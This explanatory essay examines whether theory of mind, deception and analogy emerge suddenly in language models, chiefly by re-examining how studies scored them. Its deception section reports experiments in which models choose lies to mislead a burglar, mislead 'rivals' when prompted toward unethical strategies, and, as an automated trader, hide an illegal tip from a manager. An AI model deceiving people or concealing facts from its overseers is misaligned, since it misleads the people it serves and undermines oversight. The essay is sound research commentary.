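A fairer score would use only the belief prompts and compare each false-belief story with its controls. In the popcorn story, the score would be the probability the model gives to "chocolate" when Sam has only seen the label, minus the probability it gives when Sam has looked inside. A model that always answers with the label, or always with the real contents, would get a difference of zero. Only a model whose answer depends on what Sam has seen would get a large difference. Because the score uses probabilities, it can also show partial progress.

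In the February preprint, Kosinski fed davinci-003 the popcorn story one sentence at a time and asked after each sentence what Sam, who had found the bag, would love eating. After the story said that Sam could not see inside, the model gave "chocolate" a probability of about 80%. This fell to about 0% after she opened the bag. He found a similar pattern in the story of John and the cat. The model's prediction about John changed if Mark moved the cat while John was there, but not if Mark moved it while John was away.

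These are two stories and one model. Kosinski posted his tasks and the models' responses online, but nobody appears to have published a rescoring of them by this method. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, using different stories and 41 models whose parameters are public. The stories come from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), which gave the same texts to GPT-3 and to human participants.

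There are 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, for a total of 192 stories. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is away or while he is watching. The story ends with an unfinished sentence about where David thinks the wine is, or where he goes to get it. For each story, Trott and colleagues took the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities for the two locations, in this case garage over fridge. The result is positive if "garage" is more probable and negative if "fridge" is. They then tested whether this number was higher when David had missed the move.

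It was reliably higher in 14 of the 41 models. When Trott and colleagues scored answers as simply right or wrong, the models averaged 56.4%, only a little better than guessing, and the best reached 74.5%. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. That slope is modest, but it comes from a straight line fitted to many different models, and such a line would also slope upwards if accuracy rose in a single step. The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, is less than half the size of the largest ones in the sample.

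The 2022 study had used davinci-002, the release that solved 5% of Kosinski's tasks. Trott and colleagues describe its accuracy in the 2022 study as roughly the same as that of their best models. The stories differ, but most of the gap between about 75% and 5% is what one would expect, since the 2022 study marked single answers and Kosinski marked sets of 16.

The human participants in the wine stories were right 82.7% of the time. If people got each of Kosinski's 16 answers right at that rate, with independent errors, they would solve 5% of his tasks, the same as davinci-002. Even if they made errors only on the eight belief prompts, they would solve 22%. Each participant answered only one question, so nobody knows how one person's errors would cluster. But the calculation casts doubt on Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-old children. The figure for children comes from a meta-analysis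 of 178 studies. Kosinski had pointed out in February that children, unlike the models, did not have to pass several variants of a task to get credit, and this difference makes the comparison unfair to GPT-4.

### What changes as models get larger

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on the same 192 stories. Their results for OLMo 2, a model family with published training data, are especially useful because its four sizes follow a similar training recipe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of the main phase of training. The last row gives the averages of the other four rows.

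| Story, and last sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "David goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "David thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "David goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "David thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Average | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

Average accuracy over all four rows rises by 5, 7 and 9 points, with no sudden jump. Theory of mind would seem to have emerged if someone tested only false beliefs with the word "thinks", where accuracy climbs from 29% to 94% between the smallest model and the one with 13 billion parameters. But over the same range, accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" falls from 75% to 19%. The larger model was much more likely to predict that the character would be wrong, whether or not David had seen Marta move the wine.

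This distortion comes from testing only one side of a distinction, as Kosinski's study did before he added the controls. It is unrelated to exact-match scoring or a shortage of test items.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model would have to get all four versions of a story right, so its score could not be higher than the lowest figure in its column. The model with 7 billion parameters, which is right 57% of the time on average, could pass at most 4% of the sets, and the model with 32 billion could pass at most 35%.

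Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain the effect of "thinks" by how people use the word. Someone who says "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" usually doesn't know whether Bo went, or knows that he didn't. If they knew he had gone, they would more naturally say "Alex knows". A model trained on human writing can pick up this association between "thinks" and mistaken beliefs. To test this, the researchers computed how the internal activity of an OLMo 2 model differed between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of a story, and added that difference to the model's activity while it processed other stories. In the "goes to get" versions, the model became better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also sways people, about as much as it sways a typical model in their sample.

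Kosinski had warned in his first version that the phrase "She believes that" might hint that the belief was wrong, and he added prompts that avoid the phrase, such as the one about what Sam loves eating.

Researchers can also look for a sudden change by following a model through its training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of OLMo 2 models and the older Pythia models saved at successive points in training. The Pythia models, which had seen about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, even though it had seen far more text than the Pythia models. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training. Improvement therefore required both enough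 parameters and enough text, so a threshold stated in parameters alone would be incomplete.

Some of the changes Rivière and colleagues report were abrupt. Late in the training of the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" dropped below chance, while accuracy on false beliefs without "thinks" rose. Like multiple choice grade, their accuracy measure depends only on which of the two answers is more probable, so these jumps are weak evidence for a sudden change inside the model.

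Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who moved the object. Marta has just put the wine in the fridge, so she cannot be wrong about where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model tended to favour the original location. It could usually identify where the object was at the start and end of a story, an ability it acquired before it did well on false beliefs. But it was poor at identifying who had put the object in its first location, which is needed to work out who believes what.

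### The 2025 letter in PNAS

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's article, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) interpreted the scores differently. They saw a "sudden jump in performance in newer models" and thought developers had probably trained or engineered the models to pass theory-of-mind tests. They argued that such explicit training would make a model attribute false beliefs to characters who have none. To test for this, they proposed a story that resembles a standard false-belief task but has a transparent container, so the character can see what is inside. If a model still attributed a false belief to the character, that would be evidence of such training.

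This argument first assumes that the jump was real, but the scoring rule could have produced much of it. Even a real jump would not show that GPT-4 was deliberately trained on these tests, since it may also have been larger or trained on more text. Pang and colleagues could still be right that some models have had special training on such tests, but nobody outside the companies can check.

The results for OLMo 2 suggest that the transparent-container test would not establish whether a model had been explicitly trained. The larger OLMo 2 models attribute false beliefs to characters who know the truth, an error that Pang and colleagues would count as a sign of explicit training. The models already make this error at the end of the main phase of training, before any fine-tuning on instructions or human preferences. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data for the 192 stories and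 did not find them. The data may well include other stories of the same type, but a model can apparently learn to make this error from ordinary text.

Kosinski does not seem to have published a reply to the letter. He had already discussed transparent containers in his study, because davinci-003 failed true-belief stories that involved them. He thought the failure might show only that the model did not understand transparency, and compared the model to a child who misses a question on an intelligence test because she has never heard of a regatta. He may be right, but almost any failure could be explained this way, which makes his claim harder to test.

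Pang and colleagues also call for stories that differ from the published ones in their whole pattern, not just in their names and objects. Later research has partly done this.

### Later models and harder stories

GPT-4 did well on a wider range of tests soon after Kosinski's study. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that it matched or beat humans on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 100% on stories neuroscientists had written to locate theory of mind in the human brain. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested chains of beliefs such as "I think that you believe that she knows" in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order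 theory of mind tasks*. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on chains with six levels.

Kosinski's 75% is older than these results and applies to one early release of GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn davinci-002, so nobody can collect new probabilities from it. The 2026 studies of OLMo 2 and similar models do not show how well the best models now perform either. Trott and colleagues deliberately left out the leading commercial systems, whose makers do not disclose how they train them. The researchers expect that those systems might well do better.

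Models that score high on standard stories can also score very low on unusual, more complicated ones. In a 2025 study, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to generate stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move things in many combinations, and then searched for the ones that were hardest for models. On these, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, got 9% right, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got none. Because the stories were selected for difficulty, 9% is not an estimate of GPT-4o's general accuracy in judging beliefs.

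### How a model arrives at the answer

Test scores alone cannot show whether a model tracks beliefs, recalls a familiar plot or does something else. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) instead examines the internal workings of two models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model.

They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded each head's output on one story, inserted it while the model processed a slightly different story, and measured how much the model's answer shifted. In one pair of stories, Alice sees a food truck move to another street in the first story and misses the move in the second. If inserting a head's output from the second story into the first makes the model more likely to answer with the old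 street, that head helps determine the answer.

Two largely separate groups of heads mattered. Heads in the middle layers of the network respond when Alice's belief no longer matches the world. Heads in later layers retrieve the street name, and the signal from the middle layers influences whether they retrieve the old location or the new one. When Sahin and colleagues changed both the correct answer and whether the belief matched reality at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate experiments.

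The middle heads are not specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues also wrote stories about a photograph of the truck, taken before or after the move, and short Python programs. A copy of a Python list keeps its old contents when the original changes, while a second name for the same list shows the new contents. Like Alice's outdated belief, an outdated photograph and an independent copy differ from the current state of things, but neither involves a mind. Mostly the same heads were active in all three cases. Their effects correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

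Sahin and colleagues also extracted the signal for "out of date" from the photograph stories and added it to the heads while the model read about Alice. This signal shifted the answers at least as strongly as the signal from the belief stories did. The signal from the Python programs had about three quarters of that effect.

The model uses the same machinery for Python lists as for false-belief stories, which counts against the idea that it merely remembers how the stories end. This also doesn't support the idea that the model has a special faculty for understanding minds. It seems to handle these stories with a general method for keeping an old state apart from the current one. That fits Kosinski's claim that the ability is a by-product of learning to predict text, since such a method is useful for predicting many kinds of writing.

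Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, each with a single change, so their experiment may have missed other circuits in the model that are specific to beliefs. They also did not compare models of different sizes or follow one through training. Their study therefore cannot show whether the heads that detect outdated information develop gradually, or whether they exist in small models that fail Kosinski's tasks.

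## Did the ability to deceive appear suddenly?

Hagendorff went beyond the false-belief tests by asking models to choose the action that would give someone a false belief. GPT-4 chose it in 98% to 100% of the simple scenes. He describes GPT-2 and most GPT-3 models as clearly failing.

### The burglar scenes

In July 2023 Hagendorff tested ten models, including many from OpenAI's GPT series and the open models BLOOM and FLAN-T5, on two kinds of scene. In one, the burglar asks about two rooms, such as a dining room with a Ming vase and a library with only a worn paperback. In the other, the model has a label naming the valuable item and must stick it on one of two containers before the burglar arrives. An answer counts as deceptive if it would lead a burglar who believes it to the worthless object.

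Each kind of scene also has a harder, second-order version, in which a friend warns that the burglar knows about the planned trick. A burglar who expects a lie will go to the room the model doesn't name. The model has to tell the truth to mislead him, so the truthful answer counts as deceptive in this version.

Hagendorff had GPT-4 write 120 variants of each of these four templates, with new names, rooms and objects but the same structure. He presented the options in both orders, so every model gave 240 answers per template. He switched off random variation in the answers, so a model nearly always gave its most probable answer. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers.

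| | Room, simple | Label, simple | Room, burglar expects a trick | Label, burglar expects a trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89.58 | 97.92 | 5.83 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4 | 98.33 | 100 | 11.67 | 62.08 |
| ChatGPT, told to reason step by step | not reported | not reported | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | not reported | not reported | 70.00 | 72.92 |

Most of the second-order scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. In those scenes, the models kept choosing the lie that works on an unsuspecting burglar. An older GPT-3 release, davinci-001, scored higher than ChatGPT on the same tasks, averaging 48.33%, although it was probably guessing.

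In a separate set of false-belief tasks, Hagendorff asked GPT-4 where a person who had been warned of a trick would look. It answered correctly 95.42% of the time when the task involved rooms and 98.75% when it involved labels. GPT-4 could therefore predict what a warned person would do, but its choice of what to tell a warned burglar about the rooms usually didn't reflect this.

In one wrong answer, GPT-4 put the label on the box with the rubber duck and explained that the burglar, expecting a trick, would take the chest with the valuable artifact. It then contradicted itself by concluding that he would end up with the duck.

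Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on the room task by 58 points, with no change to its parameters. Whether a researcher concluded that GPT-4 had some ability in second-order deception would therefore have depended on whether they used that prompt or the plain one. In an interview for Marketplace's *AI is learning how to lie* (2024), Hagendorff said that the newer models GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were starting to handle even the complex scenes well, but he gave no figures.

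### Was davinci-003 only guessing?

Hagendorff's abstract calls deception strategies "nonexistent in earlier LLMs", but he writes in the article that a threshold is "difficult to define". The two statements are hardest to reconcile for davinci-003, which gave deceptive answers 62.71% of the time. He describes that rate as chance level and as proof that the model could not understand deception.

He gives this figure while discussing the two simple tasks, which have 480 answers between them, and 62.71% corresponds to 301 of those. If a model guesses, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in its score, is

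√(0.5 × 0.5 / 480) = 2.3 percentage points

The score is 12.7 points above 50%, or about 5.6 standard errors. Independent guesses would almost never produce a gap that large. A model that always picked the first option would not produce it either, because reversing the options brings its score back to 50%.

Hagendorff's own statistical tests also support this. GPT-4 scored 62.08% on the harder label task, and although it gave only 240 answers, he reports that the score differs significantly from 50% (p < 0.001). He calls GPT-4's performance on these tasks weak, which is reasonable, but weak performance can still be better than chance.

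The calculation treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence, which is too generous. The 120 variants share one structure and much of their wording, so whatever leads a model to the right answer in the library may also lead it there in the attic. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per template, and r is the correlation between answers to the same template. With n = 480 and m = 240, a correlation of only 0.02 makes the 480 answers equivalent to 83 independent ones and reduces davinci-003's lead over chance to 2.3 standard errors. A correlation of 0.1 makes them equivalent to 19 and reduces the lead to 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

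Nobody has published the correlation for davinci-003, but templates clearly affect scores. GPT-4's two second-order scores, 11.67% and 62.08%, differ by 50 points on tasks meant to test the same skill. In *BeHonest*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 variants of each simple burglar task, gave them to Meta's Llama models, and found even larger gaps. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers.

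| | Room | Label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 94 | 42 | 68 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 94 | 30 | 62 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 48 | 72 | 60 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters averages 62%, almost the same as davinci-003. It was not guessing, since it scored 94% on one task and 30% on the other. An average near 60% may come from a model that is slightly better than chance at every task, or from one that does well on one task and usually gets another wrong. Hagendorff's text gives only the average for davinci-003.

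"Nonexistent" is therefore too strong a word for davinci-003, because its answers lean towards deception. But those answers come from only two templates, so they can't show that the model would lean the same way in other stories.

### Size and willingness in the Llama results

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, took the burglar-scene results to suggest that deceptive capability may increase with scale. The Llama results do not fit a simple version of that idea. Within Llama 2, the average falls slightly as the models get larger, and the smaller Llama 3 model outperforms a Llama 2 model almost nine times its size. Hagendorff also lists BLOOM among the clear failures, although its 176 billion parameters make it about as large as the biggest GPT-3 model.

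A model can also score low for reasons other than inability. Chern and colleagues included a scene in which the model must help a burglar mislead the police. GPT-4o did not give a deceptive answer in any of the variants, although it had scored 100% on both simple tasks. The researchers conclude that OpenAI's models distinguish between harmless and harmful purposes.

The opposite happened with the two smaller Llama 2 models. Some of their non-deceptive answers included claims to be creating a "red herring" to mislead the burglar. Chern and colleagues attribute such answers to poor reasoning, not honesty. A researcher who counts only the choices can't distinguish a failed attempt to deceive from honesty.

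### Which parts of the measurement argument apply

Hagendorff gave credit for each answer separately, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced his results. Under Kosinski's rule, a model would have had to get 16 room scenes right to earn a point. If errors were independent, ChatGPT's score would have fallen from 89.58% to 17% and GPT-4's from 98.33% to 76%. These figures are close to the scores Kosinski reported for the two models, though the match is partly luck.

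Two other parts of the argument do apply. With two-option grading, the score on a question jumps from wrong to right once the model favors the correct option, even if its preference shifted gradually. Questions written from one template are also more likely to make this switch at about the same model size, which makes the average score jump. Hagendorff published the models' answers but not the probabilities of the two options, so it is unclear how close davinci-003 came to the correct choice on the questions it got wrong.

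The other part is the sorting of models into those that can deceive and those that cannot. On the two simple tasks, the average scores of the four models discussed in the text are

- GPT-2 XL: 49.58%
- davinci-003: 62.71%
- ChatGPT: 93.75%
- GPT-4: 99.17%

Describing the first two models as operating at chance level and the last two as performing extremely well hides an intermediate case in the numbers.

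The results also include a 31-point step between davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Each answer counted separately, so the step means that many answers changed between these two releases. An increase in model size probably did not cause this. OpenAI says it made ChatGPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning davinci-003 for chat, and *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) infers that the two are likely of similar size. Hagendorff's suggestion that models need enough parameters to learn deceptive strategies may explain why GPT-2 failed, but it doesn't explain this step, the biggest among the four models.

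### An error that emerged and disappeared

Hagendorff's study with Fabi and Kosinski, published in Nature Computational Science, found a change at the same point in the series. The researchers gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles each day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave is half full. The answer is 59 days, but many people say 30. The researchers sorted answers into correct ones, tempting errors like "30 days", and anything else, such as GPT-1's "a lot". They gave the same puzzles to 455 people.

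| | Tempting error | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | under 5% | 15% |
| GPT-3 curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The error became more common from babbage to curie to davinci, which are progressively larger versions of GPT-3. The error rate then dropped by 65 points between two models of probably similar size, although the earlier trend suggested that it would hold steady or rise. Scale may explain that trend, but the drop must have another explanation. Hagendorff and colleagues also consider it unlikely that larger size alone caused the change.

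The score for correct answers is also misleading for the earlier models. It falls from 15% to 5% between curie and davinci-003, but almost all of curie's correct answers came from a type of puzzle that a model can solve by repeating the number that appears most often in the question. Davinci-003 made progress because it usually understood the question, even though it then gave the tempting wrong answer. A researcher who counted only correct answers would see a decline and date the first sign of improvement to ChatGPT.

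Hagendorff and colleagues examined several explanations for the drop. ChatGPT often wrote out its reasoning before answering, which davinci-003 did not do unprompted. But when the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. More extensive training on human feedback may have helped, and so may similar puzzles in the training data. Similar puzzles are a less convincing explanation for the results of the study's other test, which used 50 varied questions with a hidden false assumption, such as how many animals Moses took on the Ark. Correct answers on that test rose from 18% for davinci-003 to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5.

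Davinci-003 also scored much higher than 5% when it was prompted differently. Adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" raised its accuracy to 28%. On the easiest type of puzzle, two solved examples raised it from 2% to 92%. The model could therefore score low without examples on puzzles it was able to solve, and the same could be true of the burglar scenes, where Hagendorff gave no examples.

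Both studies show a large change between davinci-003 and ChatGPT, so training for chat is a plausible cause in both. Nobody has tested this for deception by comparing the same model before and after that training. However, *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) reports that fine-tuning after the main phase of training improved general comprehension but tended to lower accuracy on the harder theory-of-mind questions. The study tested open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral on stories that included characters hiding an inconvenient truth.

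### Deceiving in a story and deceiving on one's own initiative

The burglar scenes test whether a model can work out which action would mislead someone, not whether it would mislead anyone without being given a reason. In the PNAS version, Hagendorff says his experiments measure a capability and not a "drive" to deceive.

Hagendorff also ran the simple scenes without a burglar. The other person only wanted to look at the valuable item or, in the label version, into one of the boxes. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 1 of 240 answers, compared with 98.33% of answers when there was a theft to prevent. It still put the label on the wrong box 22.92% of the time. He sees a slight misalignment in results like this, but a wrong label could just as well be a mistake, since the prompt gave GPT-4 no goal. When he added an introduction that described other people as rivals and invited unethical strategies,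 GPT-4 misled them in 59.58% of the room scenes and 90.83% of the label scenes.

Hagendorff told Marketplace that the models had deceived more or less autonomously, because the prompt gave them the goal of preventing a theft but left the method to them. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects that the prompt supplies both the goal and a full description of who knows what. He accepts that the newer models are more capable, but argues that a new ability does not show where the aim behind it came from. The scenes also list the deceptive act as one of two options, so the model only has to recognise it.

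To test the effect of a goal alone, Shkolnikov used a different story with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the story, an automated trader called Alpha acts on an illegal tip, and its manager later asks about the trade. In one prompt, Shkolnikov gave Alpha the goal of keeping its profits and warned that an honest report would forfeit them. In another, he added the method, which was to attribute the trade to public analysis and leave out the tip. He used the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers to measure their preference for concealing the tip.

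Adding the method raised that preference by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A motive alone was therefore much less effective than telling the models what to do, although Shkolnikov cautions that this doesn't show they can't devise such a strategy themselves.

Another of his experiments gives more support to the idea that models take account of whom they could mislead. He removed any financial advantage from lying and varied only whether the manager already knew about the tip. Both models preferred concealment more when she did not know. The difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when he worded the question positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when he worded it negatively. He still supplied the scenario, and the models may have learned from their training data how such stories usually go.

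## Does the argument apply to the claim about analogy?

Webb and colleagues' main results compare a single model, davinci-003, with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They did not compare small models with large ones. They use "emergent" to mean that the model solved problems without direct training on them, not that it crossed a threshold in scale, so the main results contain no jump that the measurement argument could explain.

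### Four kinds of analogy

The digit matrices, a text version of Raven's test, can combine several rules, one for each position in a cell. Webb and colleagues give this example:

| | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| Row 2 | 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The first digits in each row are 5, 8 and 1 in some order. The third row already has 1 and 5, so the missing cell starts with 8. The second digit stays the same along a row, which gives 2. The third digits are always 3, 2 and 7, so the last one must be 3. The answer is 8 2 3.

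In letter-string problems, the solver sees a change, such as a b c d becoming a b c e, and makes the same change to another string, so i j k l becomes i j k m. Harder versions reverse the second string or double each letter. In the verbal analogies, the solver chooses the fourth word, as in "love is to hate as rich is to" either "poor" or "wealthy".

In the last kind of problem, the test-taker reads a story and decides which of two others is more analogous to it. One story is about a hawk that gives feathers to a hunter, who then promises never to shoot at hawks. In the right answer, a country sells computers to a neighbor that has attacked it, and the neighbor promises not to attack again. The wrong answer has the same countries and computers, but the sale comes first and the neighbor attacks anyway.

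The table compares the model with students. An odds ratio above 1 means that the model did better.

| Task | Students | What counted as correct | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, answer written out | 40 | Every digit right | 1.88 |
| Digit matrices, answer chosen from eight | 40 | Right option chosen | 6.27 |
| Letter strings | 57 | Whole string right | 1.76 |
| Stories | 54 | Right story chosen | 0.37 |

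On the verbal analogies, the model matched or beat people on three sets of problems and did slightly worse on a fourth.

### How much the scoring matters

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If students got half of the matrices right, an odds ratio of 1.88 would mean the model got 65% right, and one of 6.27 would mean it got 86% right. The model is ahead under both scores, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which score the researcher reports.

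The multiple-choice test worked differently for the students and the model. Students wrote down an answer, then saw eight options together and picked one. Webb and colleagues never showed the model the full list. They added each option to the matrix in turn, computed the average log probability of its tokens, and took the option with the highest average as the model's choice. A tempting wrong option could therefore distract a student comparing the list, but not the model. The written answers are the fairer comparison, because both the students and the model had to produce the digits themselves.

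Exact-match scoring could also affect another finding that Webb and colleagues count among the signs of human-like reasoning. Both the model and the students did worse on matrices with more rules. Some decline would occur anyway, since more rules mean more digits to get right. But Webb and colleagues also compared three-rule problems with each other, where the number of digits is constant. Answer length can't explain why the model's accuracy still fell as the rules became more varied, and fell more steeply than the students' did.

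The letter-string results also depended on how the problems were presented. The model did worse when Webb and colleagues removed the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" or wrote the problem as a sentence, but its scores stayed within the range of the students' scores.

### The GPT-3 variants and GPT-4

In their supplement, Webb and colleagues tested three earlier versions of GPT-3, which differ from davinci-003 in training rather than size. OpenAI trained the first, the original davinci, on web text, then trained it further on computer code to make the second. It fine-tuned the second on example prompts and responses to make the third, and fine-tuned the third on human ratings to make davinci-003.

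The scores do not rise steadily along this line. The code-trained version did well on matrices and letter strings, whose regular patterns resemble code, but was close to chance on verbal analogies, where the original davinci did relatively well. Webb and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models were trained on. OpenAI also offered smaller GPT-3 models at the time, and testing them would have shown how scores varied with model size.

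The nearest thing to a jump in the study is the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on stories. Webb and colleagues report that GPT-3 reliably recognized an analogy only when both stories had similar characters, while GPT-4 also showed "some sensitivity" when the characters were different. They base this on statistical significance. With different characters, the p-value was 0.065 for GPT-3 and 0.0039 for GPT-4. These correspond to 24 and 27 correct answers out of 36, so a difference of three answers moved the result across the usual cutoff of 0.05.

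This is the same effect as in multiple choice grade, except that the threshold is a significance test. The 36 trials also use only 18 sets of stories, each shown in two orders, so they provide less information than 36 separate problems would. GPT-4's progress is clearer on stories with similar characters, where it was nearly perfect, while GPT-3's p-value corresponds to 27 correct answers out of 36.

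Webb and colleagues conclude from GPT-4's results that further scaling will probably make models more sensitive to causes in stories. The measurement argument applies to this forecast because the forecast is about model size. The evidence for it is also weak, because it comes from only two models, one of unknown size. In their supplement, they acknowledge that very little is known about GPT-4 but still attribute its improvement at least partly to scale.

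Webb and colleagues also say their results add to the "growing body of work characterizing the emergent capabilities of LLMs", citing Wei and colleagues. The citation could lead a reader to think that Webb and colleagues also found a threshold in scale, but they never tested for one.

### Analogy in models of different sizes

Other researchers have tested analogy in models of different sizes. One of the verbal sets Webb and colleagues used has 374 questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), accuracy on SAT analogies in the original GPT-3 study rose from around 30% for the model with 125 million parameters to 65% for the one with 175 billion, when the prompt included solved examples. Even the smallest model scored above chance, which does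 not fit the idea that the ability appears only above a certain size.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) provide a fuller curve in *ADAGE*. They gave models a short scene and asked which proverb fits it. In a Japanese example, a math teacher checks exam papers twice for typos, and the right proverb is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing." The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The English questions come from an older test and have five options instead of four.

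| Language (score from guessing) | 270 million parameters | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (20%) | 18.4 | 32.0 | 62.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Arabic (25%) | 24.5 | 30.0 | 50.6 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Amharic (25%) | 24.0 | 27.8 | 30.3 | 39.2 | 41.3 |

The Arabic scores follow a curve closer to an S, although Haj Ahmed and Grissom describe them as rising by roughly the same amount each time model size is multiplied by the same factor. The first step, a nearly fourfold increase in size, adds 5.5 points, and the next fourfold increase adds 20.6. The English scores climb from chance to 83% over several steps, which would look like a single jump if we compared only the smallest and largest models.

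The smallest model's score is also a poor measure of its grasp of analogy. The model chose option D almost 90% of the time, so it had not learned how to take a multiple-choice test. The study also doesn't show how evenly the probability of the right answer rose as model size increased, because it counts only whether the model chose the right proverb.

Factors other than size also affect these scores. In Qwen 3, Alibaba's family of models, Arabic accuracy rose by 20.8 points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, then by only 1.9 more up to 32 billion. In another family, Aya, the newer of two 8-billion-parameter models scored 9.1 points higher in Arabic, which Haj Ahmed and Grissom attribute to its better multilingual training.

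Small networks built for research do not always get better at analogy as they get larger. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on an artificial world with two sets of objects, where the relations within one set exactly match those within the other. The network must name an object's counterpart in the other set. Networks of width 64 (the number of values that represent each token) almost never learned to do this. Networks of width 128 and 256 learned it more often, but learning was harder again at 512. Deeper networks also did worse at first, but recovered when the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The researchers therefore warn that the poor results with depth may reflect the training settings.

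These curves also call for caution because accuracy in a single training run can only be 0 or 100%. The default settings give only ten counterpart pairs, and Minegishi and colleagues hold back a tenth of them, or one pair, for testing.

### Were the problems new to the model?

A more serious challenge to Webb and colleagues is that the model may have seen similar problems in training, and scoring its answers differently cannot settle whether it did.

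The concern is smallest for the digit matrices, because Webb and colleagues invented their format. They also wrote their own letter-string problems, but concede that websites discuss similar ones. They asked GPT-3 to describe such problems and it could not. This is weak evidence that it had not seen them in training, because a model may be unable to describe material that still influences its answers.

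Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, made the letter strings less familiar in two ways. They shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b, and they used steps of two letters instead of one. For example, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k in this alphabet. Davinci-003's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well as on the originals. The model still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which mostly require rearranging letters already in the problem.

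The measurement argument applies to this failure too. Exact match gives no credit to a model that recognizes which letter must change but moves it one place instead of two. Counting correct letters would not help much, because a model could get three out of four right by copying the string unchanged. A score below 10% shows that the model rarely produced the right answer, but not which part of the problem it got wrong.

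Hodel and West tested whether GPT-3 could handle a shuffled alphabet by giving it the problems with ordinary one-letter steps. On all but one problem type, it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. They take this as proof that it could process the new alphabet, but a loss of up to 70% of its accuracy may well reflect difficulty with the alphabet itself.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) make a similar defense in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that the shuffled problems require the model to count positions in a list, which language models do badly. GPT-4 solved only 21.7% of them. A version that could write and run code performed about as well as people (the difference was not significant, p = 0.92). When the researchers told that version not to run code, it solved 22.5%. The large improvement therefore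 came from a tool, and there is no sign that model size contributed.

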